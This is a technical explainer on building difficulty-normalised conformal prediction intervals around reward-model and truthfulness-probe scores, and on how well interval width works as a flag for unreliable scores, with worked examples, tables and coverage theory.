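# Difficulty-normalised conformal intervals as flags for unreliable reward model and probe scores

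## What is a difficulty-normalised conformal interval, and how does it flag a score?

A difficulty-normalised conformal interval is a range of values around a numerical prediction, and its width grows with an estimate of how hard the input is to predict. It is made using conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use a predictor's past errors to build intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Computer scientists developed these methods from the late 1990s on, and tested them on ordinary regression problems such as predicting house prices. Researchers have since put conformal intervals around the scores that help to train and monitor language models. An unusually wide interval might be a sign that the score inside it is unreliable. This sign is useful only if the inputs that the chosen difficulty estimate ranks high also tend to be the ones with badly wrong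 scores.

### Scores with no margin of error

A reward model is trained on human ratings or preferences to give a response a numerical score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built several from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. In the simplest version, a linear layer converts the network's internal representation at the end of a response into one number. Annotators had rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, and training reduced the squared difference between the model's number and theirs. Developers then use such a model in place of the annotators to train another language model to write responses that score well.

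To build a linear probe for truthfulness, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements through a language model and records the vector of activations at one layer for each. The researcher then fits a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for true statements and low for false ones. The language model stays unchanged. For a new statement, the probe returns this weighted sum, which people read as a measure of truthfulness.

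In both cases the output is one number, and a wrong number looks just like a right one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gave 8.0 to a response that did what the prompt asked and 20.0 to a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords. An excellent response might also have scored 20.0, and nothing in the output would distinguish the two. The training method in the example, group relative policy optimisation, compares each response's score with the average for its group. The 20.0 raised that average to 9.0, so the good response received a slight penalty (−0.15) and the bad one a large bonus (+1.66). This single case was picked to illustrate the problem and doesn't show how often it happens.

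### Split conformal prediction

*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) addresses the same problem, that regression methods gave only a "bare prediction". Its method is now usually called split conformal prediction. It needs a set of labelled examples, each with an input x and a true value y, and a tolerated failure rate α, such as 0.1.

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set. Let n be the number of examples in the calibration set.
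2. Train the predictor f on the training set alone.
3. For every calibration example, compute the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
4. Sort these n errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. (The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.) Call this error q.
5. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The calibration set has to stay out of training because a predictor fits its own training examples too well. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that errors on the training data tend to be too small, so intervals based on them can miss the true value far more often than they should.

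Calibrating on held-out data guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over all inputs. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, because larger calibration errors produce wider intervals. The errors also don't have to follow a normal distribution or any other known distribution.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction* (Zeni, Fontana and Vantini, 2020) defines as the joint probability distribution of the examples staying the same however they are shuffled. This is a weaker assumption than independence. Cards dealt from a deck without replacement are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next one. For a reward model, the new response must come from the same source as the calibration responses. This is restrictive because a language model keeps changing how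 it writes during training.

To prove this, we treat f as fixed and add the error on the new example to the n calibration errors, which makes n + 1 errors in all. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. If no two errors are equal, the new error is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise it. Lei and colleagues also show that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1), so the intervals are not wastefully wide on average.

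The "+1" in the formula counts the new example, and it matters when calibration data are scarce. With α = 0.1 and eight calibration examples, k is 9, but there are only eight errors, so the interval must be infinitely wide to guarantee 90% coverage. A finite interval requires at least nine calibration examples for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage.

These intervals are useless for flagging, though, because q comes from the calibration set and does not depend on the new input. Lei and colleagues describe the width as "exactly constant". In the case above, the 8.0 and the 20.0 would both get plus or minus q, so any limit on the width would flag every response or none.

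### Dividing each error by the expected error

The 2002 paper already contained the fix. Suppose that, besides the predictor, there is a difficulty estimate σ(x): a positive number, computed without the label, for how large the error on input x is likely to be. In step 3, replace each absolute error by the normalised score

|y − f(x)| / σ(x).

Sort the normalised scores and take the k-th smallest as before. This is the calibrated multiplier, q̂. A candidate value y belongs in the interval for a new input if its normalised score is no larger than q̂, that is, if |y − f(x)| ≤ q̂σ(x). The interval is therefore

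f(x) ± q̂σ(x),

and its half-width q̂σ(x) now varies from input to input.

*Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014) explains why the error is divided by σ. If two examples have the same error, it is stranger on the one whose prediction was expected to be more accurate. An error of 0.9 gives a normalised score of 3 when σ is 0.3, but only 0.75 when σ is 1.2.

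Researchers have defined σ in many ways. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) trained a second regression to predict the logarithm of the absolute error, then exponentiated the prediction to keep the estimate positive. Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk extended the idea to nearest-neighbour predictors in *Normalized nonconformity measures for regression conformal prediction* (2008). Lei and colleagues estimated the average absolute error near x and called the resulting intervals "locally-weighted". Dewolf (2024) uses the term "difficulty function" for σ in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*.

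The guarantee still holds after this change, because the rank argument does not depend on the scores being absolute errors. It requires only that σ, like f, comes from the training set or from some other source that does not favour particular calibration examples. Even if σ were replaced by random positive numbers, the intervals would still contain the true value 90% of the time. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman write that even with a totally wrong choice of score, the regions "will be useless, but they will never be misleading". That is true for someone who only wants to know whether y lies in the interval, but someone who reads the width as a warning can be misled, because a careless choice of σ gives wide intervals to the wrong inputs.

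Only the relative size of σ across inputs matters, not its overall scale. If σ doubles for every input, every normalised score halves, so q̂ halves too and the intervals stay the same. The difficulty estimate, such as the spread of several models' answers or a distance between vectors, can therefore be in any units, and calibration converts it into the units of the score.

Lei and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval in a small simulation. They generated 1,000 points along a wave, with noise that grew from left to right, and used them to build constant-width and normalised 90% intervals. On 5,000 new points, the constant-width intervals covered 89.7% of the true values with an average length of 1.247, while the normalised ones covered 89.9% with an average length of 1.105. The constant-width intervals were too wide on the left, where there was little noise, and too narrow on the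 right. In a companion run with even noise, normalising had no advantage, and the normalised intervals were slightly longer because of randomness in the estimate of σ.

The gains on real data were uneven. In the 2002 paper's results for Boston house prices, normalising cut the median width of the 99% intervals from $29,400 to $23,500 with one version of the predictor, but raised the median width of the 90% intervals from $9,500 to $9,700 with another. Normalising was meant to shorten intervals, so the early papers report widths and coverage. Neither measures whether the predictions with wide intervals are also the ones with large errors, which must be the case for width to work as a flag.

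### A worked example

Take a reward model that predicts helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, a calibration set of 19 rated responses, and α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Compute the 19 normalised scores, sort them, and suppose that the 18th smallest is 2.0. So q̂ = 2.0. (Nineteen is a convenient number for arithmetic, because 20 × 0.9 needs no rounding. For the same reason Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman chose calibration sets of 99, 299 and 399.)

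A new response, A, gets a score of 2.8 and has σ = 0.3, so its interval is 2.8 ± 0.6, or 2.2 to 3.4. Another new response, B, gets a score of 0.4 and has σ = 1.2, so its interval is 0.4 ± 2.4, or −2.0 to 2.8. If the user distrusts any score with a half-width above 1.5, only response B's score gets a flag.

No rating can be below 0, so one could cut the interval for B to 0 to 2.8 without losing coverage. It is better to apply the width limit before cutting, since otherwise scores near either end of the scale get narrow intervals merely because the scale stops there.

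### Three kinds of flag

The limit of 1.5 on the half-width is an example of a threshold flag. Since q̂ is 2.0 for every input, this amounts to a limit of 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 on σ. q̂ depends on the failure rate α, so α also affects which scores are flagged. At α = 0.05, q̂ would be the 19th smallest normalised score, which is the largest. If that were 3.0, the limit on σ would drop to 0.5, and more scores would be flagged for the same responses. The number of flags also depends on the batch, and a batch of easy inputs may produce none.

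A top-k flag instead marks the widest k per cent of intervals. This suits a team that can have people check, say, one response in twenty. Calibration doesn't affect which responses the flag picks, because the multiplier scales every σ equally and leaves their order unchanged. The flag also marks k per cent of every batch, even if all the scores in it are fine.

A boundary flag starts from a decision. Suppose a developer keeps responses that score above c = 3 and throws the rest away. The flag goes up when the interval contains 3, since the true rating might then lie on the other side. The condition for this is

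|f(x) − c| / σ(x) < q̂,

so this flag ranks inputs by their distance from the boundary in units of σ, and no longer by σ alone. The order can reverse completely. The table adds a response C, with a score of 2.0 and σ = 0.9.

| Response | Score | σ(x) | Interval | Half-width above 1.5 | Widest third | Distance from 3, divided by σ | Interval contains 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.2 to 3.4 | no | no | 0.67 | yes |
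| B | 0.4 | 1.2 | −2.0 to 2.8 | yes | yes | 2.17 | no |
| C | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 3.8 | yes | no | 1.11 | yes |

Response A has the narrowest interval of the three but still gets a boundary flag, because an error of just over 0.2 would change the decision. Response B's score might be off by more than two points, and the developer would still be right to discard the response. A boundary flag marks decisions that could be wrong, which is sensible, but the inputs it marks are often not the ones with large errors. An experiment showing that one kind of flag is useful therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

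The 2002 paper also describes a way to make the boundary flag graded. The method is to choose a region first and find the highest confidence level at which it holds, rather than choosing a confidence level and computing an interval. For response B, the region is "below 3". Response B is 2.17σ from the boundary, and this distance exceeds at least 18 of the 19 calibration scores, which supports a confidence of at least 90%.

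### An error needs a target

Everything so far has relied on an observed true value y, which rating data provides. If an annotator rated a response 1 and the reward model scored it 3.5, the error is 2.5. Pan and colleagues also fit their intervals to observed rewards, though they get the width from estimated quantiles of the reward rather than from a separate σ.

Much of the data for reward models looks different. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the rewards r(a) and r(b) of the two responses and sets the probability that a wins to

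1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 8 and 20 give the same probability as rewards of 108 and 120, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is right. Such a model therefore has no y to subtract from the score, and step 3 of the recipe is impossible. We can use the data to check whether the model picked the wrong winner, but not whether it scored one response three points too high.

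One can still draw an interval around such a reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses bounds of the form r ± βu, where u might be the disagreement among several models and β is a scaling factor. These bounds have the same form as f(x) ± q̂σ(x), but q̂ is computed from observed errors, and β cannot be because errors in the reward are not observed. The tests in *RewardUQ* therefore use pairs of responses. They count the pairs whose intervals do not overlap, separating those the model ranked correctly from those it ranked incorrectly, and they compare bounds on the probability of winning with how often responses actually won. These tests are useful for assessing comparisons, but they do not test whether an interval contains the "true" reward of a single response.

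An interval for the reward itself therefore needs ratings or some other observed number. For pairs, this can be a graded preference. Wang and colleagues' annotators recorded how much better the winner was on a scale from −3 to 3, so we can measure the error of a model that predicts this strength. For a probe, the target is usually a label, 1 for true and 0 for false, and a boundary flag can go up even when the interval contains only one of the two labels. For example, if a probe returns 0.7 with a half-width of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.2. It raises the flag because it contains the cut-off of 0.5, but it includes only the label for "true".

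Ratings are an imperfect target. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point scale is too coarse to record these preferences, so part of the reward model's measured error is rounding. Annotators also disagree with one another, and an interval has to be wide enough to cover their disagreement as well as the model's mistakes. Intervals can also be too narrow, which is harder to notice. If annotators overrate long answers, a reward model that has learned to do the same makes only small errors on those answers when measured against the ratings, so calibration doesn't widen the intervals there.

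## What does the coverage guarantee say about a flagged input?

In the worked example, a procedure with 90% coverage gave response B a wide interval, from −2.0 to 2.8. This doesn't mean that B's true rating has a 90% chance of lying in that interval, because the rank argument is about an input drawn at random, before anyone has looked at it. Once we know that the input is B, or just that its interval is among the widest, the chance could be 99% or zero.

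### Marginal and conditional coverage

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the rate at which intervals contain the true value for one kind of input, or for one exact input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If the ranges have 95% marginal coverage, they are right for 95% of patients overall. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

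*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) gives an example in which two groups of points follow the same trend, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one group and 0.5 in the other. Constant-width intervals calibrated at 80% cover 80% of all the points, but they cover 100% of the less noisy group and 60% of the noisier one.

The table compares constant-width intervals with intervals scaled by a difficulty estimate σ, first with the correct values of σ and then with the two groups' values swapped. We assume that the noise is normal, the groups are equally large and the predictor gets the trend exactly right.

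| Difficulty estimate | Half-width, quiet group | Half-width, noisy group | Coverage, quiet group | Coverage, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (constant width) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 100% | 60% |
| correct σ (0.1 and 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.64 | 80% | 80% |
| swapped σ (0.5 and 0.1) | 2.10 | 0.42 | 100% | 60% |

All three rows have 80% marginal coverage, so the guarantee holds in each. But with the swapped σ, a flag based on width would mark every point in the quiet group and none in the noisy one, when it should mark the noisy points instead.

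The coverage guarantee sets only a weak lower limit on coverage among flagged inputs. If a share π of all inputs is flagged, coverage among them is lowest when they account for every miss. It is then 1 − α/π, or zero if α exceeds π. With α = 0.1, the limit is 80% when half of all inputs are flagged. It is zero when only the widest 5% of intervals are flagged, because all of them could miss the true value and overall coverage could still be 95%. Calibrating at 99.5% would guarantee at least 90% coverage among the flagged 5%, but this takes at least 199 calibration examples and makes all the intervals wider.

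Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives limits for individual inputs in a similar way. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction α/m of inputs can have a miss probability of m or more. With α = 0.1, at most a fifth of inputs can have intervals that miss at least half the time. Knowing the variance of coverage across inputs gives a tighter bound, and Colombo proposes this variance as a measure of interval quality. Neither bound identifies which inputs have poor coverage.

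### Why no method covers every exact input

A guarantee of 90% coverage for response B itself would be better. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that useful intervals can't provide this without assumptions about the data, building on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). If a method covers the true value with probability at least 1 − α at every exact input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost any input that has zero probability of recurring.

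Ratings have a bounded scale, so the intervals can't be infinite, but *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that their expected length is still at least 1 − α times the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4 with α = 0.1, this minimum is 3.6 points. One could match it, with the same 90% coverage, by ignoring the data and reporting at random either the whole scale, with probability 0.9, or an empty set.

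The proof compares our world with a second one that is identical except that the label of one exact input, x₀, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. Since x₀ has zero probability of appearing in the calibration set, the calibration data have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the intervals the method produces for x₀. In the second world, the interval must contain a uniformly random label with probability 0.9, so its expected length must be at least 3.6. The expected length must therefore be at least 3.6 in our world too, even if the label of x₀ here is always exactly 2. For an unbounded label, we can repeat the argument with ever wider ranges, so the required expected length grows without limit.

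Strictly, this result requires inputs that never recur, and a response made of discrete tokens has some tiny probability of recurring. Vovk points out that the result doesn't apply to recurring inputs, because one can calibrate on copies of the same input. This helps little in practice. If a response has probability p, a calibration set of n examples contains it with probability at most np, and the lower bound on the expected interval length falls only from 0.9 to 0.9 − np of the scale. For a one-in-a-billion response and a thousand examples, the bound falls by a millionth of the scale.

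Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They found that no method can meet it with intervals much shorter than those from simply calibrating at 99.5%. This is because the requirement includes every possible group, even arbitrary collections of unrelated inputs. Requiring coverage only for balls (all inputs within some distance of a centre) works in low dimensions. But with 1,000 calibration examples, the negative result returns at 2,001 dimensions, at least if the method has to work for all exchangeable data. The activation vectors of large language models often have more dimensions than that.

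Assumptions about the data allow stronger guarantees. In ordinary linear regression with normal noise of constant size, the textbook prediction interval has exact coverage at every input. Under the weaker assumption that the distribution of labels changes smoothly from one input to the next, one can calibrate on nearby examples, and coverage at each input approaches the target as data accumulate. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives the remaining coverage error as on the order of (log n / n)^(s/(2s+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and s measures smoothness. With s = 1 and 10,000 calibration examples, this quantity is about 0.17 in two dimensions and 0.93 in a hundred, so local calibration on raw activation vectors looks hopeless.

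*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) divides existing methods into those that use local weights, like this one, and those that build better scores, for instance from estimated quantiles. Conditional coverage theorems for reward models that predict quantiles belong to the second type, and they also need assumptions.

### Separate calibration for each group

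Coverage can be guaranteed without such assumptions for each of a few groups fixed in advance. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that has an overall error rate of 5% but errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. Mondrian calibration corrects this by dividing the calibration set by group, computing a separate quantile of the scores in each group, and using the quantile from the new input's group. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each has coverage of at least 1 − α.

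The groups can be languages, topics, ranges of response length or ranges of σ itself. Dewolf and colleagues use three ranges of σ, each with a third of the data. Unlike a single multiplier, separate multipliers can change which inputs get flagged, because a range whose errors are small relative to σ gets a smaller multiplier. For the swapped σ in the table, the quiet group would get a multiplier of 0.256 and the noisy group one of 6.4, which brings the half-widths back to 0.13 and 0.64. The flag would then correctly mark the noisy group. Within each range, inputs are still ordered by σ, so Mondrian calibration doesn't fix mistakes in that order.

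Each group needs at least nine calibration examples of its own for a finite 90% interval, and many more for a stable one. Vovk also allows groups that depend on the label. The method then compares each candidate label only with calibration examples that have that label. For a probe, this would control the error rates on true and false statements separately.

### When a single multiplier is enough

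With a good σ, there is no need to split the data. Dewolf and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, if the normalised score has the same distribution in every group, one multiplier gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every group. So if the normalised score has the same distribution at every level of σ, the intervals have the right coverage at every level of difficulty. For a single α, it is enough that the (1 − α)-quantile is the same at every level.

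The condition holds if the data have the form

y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where μ(x) is the prediction and ε is noise whose distribution does not depend on x. Dividing the absolute error by σ(x) then leaves |ε|, which is the same for easy and hard inputs. The noise can be normal, uniform or even lopsided. The estimates can also be wrong in two specific ways without doing any harm: σ can be off by a constant factor, and the predictor can have a bias that is a constant multiple of σ. Other biases generally break the condition. For example, a reward model that adds one point to every long answer, easy or hard, violates it.

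A probe's true-or-false labels don't fit this form. Suppose a probe returns the exact probability p that a statement is true, and σ is the label's exact standard deviation, √(p(1−p)). At p = 0.5 the normalised score is always 1. At p = 0.8 it is 0.5 for true statements and 2 for false ones. A multiplier of 1 therefore covers every label at p = 0.5 but only 80% of them at p = 0.8, even though the prediction and the difficulty estimate are both exact.

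Dewolf and colleagues also tested what happens when σ is wrong. They simulated data in which the noise was a tenth of the mean, divided the inputs into three equal classes by σ, and measured the coverage of 90% intervals on 20 test sets of 1,000 points. They then repeated this with an estimate of σ that was about right for noisy inputs but far too high for low-noise ones, a pattern they had seen in fitted models.

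| σ used | Type of interval | Lowest third of σ | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true σ | constant width | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| true σ | normalised | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| wrong σ | constant width | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| wrong σ | normalised | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

These coverage figures barely show how badly the wrong σ ranks the inputs. It put the medium-noise inputs in the easiest third and an even mixture of the quietest and noisiest inputs in each of the other two. If the highest third had been flagged, half the flagged inputs would have been among the quietest, yet coverage in that third was 93.1%. The constant-width intervals look perfect in the third row only because the classes no longer separate quiet inputs from noisy ones.

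Adding enough random noise to the true σ destroyed the conditional coverage of the normalised intervals. When the data came from a mixture of two distributions, a single multiplier failed to give conditional coverage even with the true σ.

The same work proposes two checks that need only the calibration set. The first is to plot the cumulative distribution of the normalised scores for each class. If the curves meet at the height 1 − α, a single multiplier is enough. The second is to resample the scores of two classes many times and compute the difference between their (1 − α)-quantiles each time. If the range of differences excludes zero, the classes need separate multipliers. Both checks have the same weakness as the table, because when the classes are based on σ, the scores can pass even though σ ranks the inputs badly. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)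 avoids fixed classes by training a second model to predict the probability of coverage at each input.

Dewolf and colleagues compared Mondrian calibration with single multipliers for four kinds of model on six real data sets of 372 to 9,568 examples each. Mondrian coverage stayed close to 90% in each class of estimated noise. With a single multiplier, coverage was often far above or below 90%, and the same model could cover too little on one data set and too much on another. Because the true noise is unknown for real data, they could not tell whether bad intervals or badly drawn classes caused these deviations.

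### Large errors without a flag

Even perfect conditional coverage would not show that flagged scores are badly wrong. An interval that contains the true value only limits how large the error can be, and Response B's interval is compatible with an error of zero. The guarantee is more informative about unflagged scores.

Let t be the limit on the half-width, so that every unflagged input has a half-width of at most t. If an unflagged score has an error above t, the true value must lie outside its interval, and this happens for at most a share α of all inputs. Hence

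P(no flag and |y − f(x)| > t) ≤ α.

In the worked example, with t = 1.5 and α = 0.1, at most one response in ten both has a score off by more than 1.5 points and goes unflagged. The derivation does not depend on the quality of σ, so the bound holds even if σ is made of random numbers.

This guarantee is more useful when large errors are common. If r is the share of all inputs with errors above t, the flag catches at least 1 − α/r of those errors. With α = 0.1 and t = 1.5 points, it catches at least 60% of the large errors if a quarter of all scores are off by more than t. If only one score in twenty is, the flag might catch none, because the bound is negative whenever r is less than α.

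A random σ produces flags that are unrelated to the errors, so it has to flag at least 60% of all responses to catch 60% of the large errors. Calibration ensures this by raising q̂ until enough intervals are wider than the limit. An ideal σ could catch the same number of large errors by flagging only 15% of responses. The guarantee is the same for both, but with the random σ, someone has to check at least four times as many flagged responses.

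One can lower α to deal with rarer errors. With r = 5% and α = 1%, the flag catches at least 80% of the large errors. But a lower α also produces more flags, as in the worked example. A top-k flag avoids this by fixing the number of flags, but then t is whatever half-width the widest unflagged interval happens to have, and this can be far above the error that the user wants to catch. (Bounds on a chosen loss, rather than on coverage, are a more direct way to control missed errors.)

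There is a further catch, which is that α is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and it may be an unlucky one. Vovk shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate for a given calibration set is no more than

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, the upper bound on the miscoverage rate is 13.9%. For the 19 responses in the worked example, a sharper version of the same result gives a bound of about 23%.

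### When the inputs change

Everything so far assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. If 90% of the new points in the two-group example were noisy, instead of half, constant-width intervals would cover 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64% of them, down from 80%. Normalised intervals with the correct σ would still cover 80%, because they cover 80% of each group and therefore of any mixture. They keep this advantage only if σ is also correct for the unfamiliar inputs.

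Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a change in the inputs by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new ones. The weight is

w(x) = (density of new inputs at x) / (density of calibration inputs at x).

Each calibration score gets the weight of its input, and a score of infinity gets the weight of the new input. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and q̂ is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary method. The weighted method works for any score, including the normalised one.

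*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the weights with two groups whose frequencies change. In the example above, the quiet group's share falls from 50% to 10%, so its scores get a weight of 0.2 and the noisy group's get 1.8. The constant half-width then rises from 0.42 to 0.61, which restores 80% coverage overall.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test points from the same source. When they resampled the test points to favour certain values of two of the five input variables, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%.

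In practice the true ratio is unknown, but it can be estimated without new labels by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. The weight is then p/(1−p), where p is the classifier's probability that an input is new. This gave 91.0% coverage in the same experiment, but with only five input variables, the ratio was far easier to estimate than it would be for text.

The weights also make the calibration set effectively smaller, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the quantile. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw². Coverage varied from run to run about as much as it would with an unweighted calibration set of that size. If the new input's own share of the total weight exceeds α, the interval is infinite, so a threshold flag would mark that input whatever its σ.

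Besides the ratio, the method needs a calibration source that can produce every kind of input the new source can, because weighting can't make up for examples that don't exist (*KMM-CP*, 2026). The distribution of the label for any given input must also be the same in both sources. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) extends the guarantee to a single fixed calibration set and to estimated ratios, but requires calibrating at a stricter level.

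### When the scores choose the inputs

Reward models face a particularly bad kind of change when a language model (the policy) learns from their scores. Training reinforces responses that score well, whether they do so because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

Selecting responses for their high scores can sharply reduce coverage, even if the reward model and the quality of each response stay the same. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Intervals of ±1.645 around the score then have 90% coverage overall. But among responses with a score of 4, which about one response in 430 exceeds, the errors average +2 and only 31% of the intervals contain the true quality. The intervals are equally wide for all responses, so their width can't be used to flag these ones. For that, σ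 would have to be larger for responses with very high scores.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study the same problem in protein design. An engineer trains a model on measured proteins, then searches for a new protein that the model predicts to be better than all of them. The search can end up in regions where predictions are "desirable but untrustworthy". The new inputs depend on the training data, through the model, which is not the case in an ordinary change in the inputs. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

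Their solution again weights the scores by a density ratio, but the ratio is much harder to compute. For a new input and a candidate label, the method adds the pair to the training data, leaves out one training example, and retrains the model, rather than using a separate calibration set. It then computes how likely the design algorithm would have been to propose the left-out input if it had used the retrained model. It repeats this for every training example and every candidate label. This requires knowing the whole design procedure well enough to compute the probability of any input under any version of the training data. For a reward model, it would also mean retraining the policy each time, which is not realistic.

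A held-out calibration set removes most of this burden. If the policy learns only from the reward model, and the reward model wasn't trained on the calibration examples, then the new responses don't depend on those examples, and the simpler weights of Tibshirani and colleagues apply. The dependence returns if developers use the calibrated intervals in training, for example to penalise responses with wide ones. The weights are easy to compute for language models, which assign a probability to every response. If one policy generated the calibration responses and a later version generates the new ones, on the same distribution of prompts, the weight is the response's probability under the later version divided by its probability under the earlier one.

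These weights can be very large. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times more likely. It can then far outweigh the entire calibration set, which makes the interval infinite. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) describes the same tendency in protein design, where the intervals grow as the designed proteins move away from the training data. The paper suggests using the intervals mainly to choose between design algorithms or their settings. Valid intervals of this kind could flag nearly every response from a heavily optimised policy. That would be a sound warning about the policy, but it wouldn't help anyone find the worst scores.

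Fannjiang and colleagues also assume that the label for a given input stays the same. This is reasonable for proteins, because nature determines how well a given sequence works. Ratings, however, come from people, and new annotators or revised guidelines can change the rating of the same response. Weights on the inputs can't correct for that, so a developer would have to collect new ratings and recalibrate.

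## What decides which inputs are flagged?

In a difficulty-normalised interval, calibration supplies a single number, q̂, and everything that varies between inputs comes from the difficulty estimate σ. The full width of the interval for an input x is

w(x) = 2q̂σ(x).

Since q̂ is positive and the same for every input, w(x₁) > w(x₂) exactly when σ(x₁) > σ(x₂). Ranking inputs by width is therefore the same as ranking them by σ, and calibration can't change the order.

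Many changes to σ also keep the widths in the same order. Adding a constant to σ to avoid dividing by almost zero makes the widths more alike without reordering them. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) divides each error by a root of a predicted variance. The square root gives widths proportional to the standard deviation. Higher roots bring the widths closer together, but they become equal only in the limit. Two sets of intervals can therefore look quite different and still have the same widest 5%.

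*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that the intervals stay the same if one applies the same increasing function to every error score, for example by squaring it. Only transformations that differ from input to input make some intervals wider than others, and Colombo (2023), in *On training locally adaptive CP*, treats division by σ(x) as one of these.

### Two valid estimates that flag different inputs

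Suppose a reward model's errors are normally distributed around zero. A tenth of the responses contain code, and another tenth are poems. The errors have a standard deviation of 3 points for responses with code and 1 point for all others, including the poems.

One difficulty estimate, the code estimate, correctly assigns σ = 3 to code and σ = 1 to everything else. A second, the poem estimate, assigns σ = 3 to poems and σ = 1 to everything else, perhaps because its designer assumed that poems are hard to judge.

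With the code estimate, every normalised score is the absolute value of a standard normal variable Z, so 90% coverage needs q̂ = 1.645. With the poem estimate, the normalised scores are three times too large for code and three times too small for poems, so q̂ has to solve

0.1 · P(|Z| ≤ q̂/3) + 0.1 · P(|Z| ≤ 3q̂) + 0.8 · P(|Z| ≤ q̂) = 0.9.

The solution is about 1.889. The table also includes constant-width intervals, for which σ is 1 everywhere.

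| Difficulty estimate | q̂ | Half-width: code | Half-width: poems | Half-width: rest | Coverage: code | Coverage: poems | Coverage: rest | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.932 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 48% | 95% | 95% | 1.93 |
| code estimate | 1.645 | 4.93 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.97 |
| poem estimate | 1.889 | 1.89 | 5.67 | 1.89 | 47% | 100% | 94% | 2.27 |

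All three rows have 90% coverage overall. If we flag the widest tenth of intervals, the code estimate flags every response that contains code and the poem estimate flags every poem, so no response is flagged by both. About 3.4% of responses have an error above 3 points. The code estimate flags 93% of these responses, while the poem estimate flags less than 1%. Flagging a random tenth of all responses would catch 10% of them.

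Calibration does affect how many responses are flagged when the flag is a fixed limit on the half-width. With a limit of 1.8, the code estimate still flags only the code, but the poem estimate flags every response, because its larger multiplier raises the half-width of even the ordinary responses to 1.89.

The calibration result doesn't show which estimate is better. The multiplier doesn't show it, because the code estimate would also get q̂ = 1.889 if we shrank all its values by 13%. Coverage doesn't show it either, because any departure from the target must come from chance or an implementation mistake. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) doesn't compare methods by coverage for this reason.

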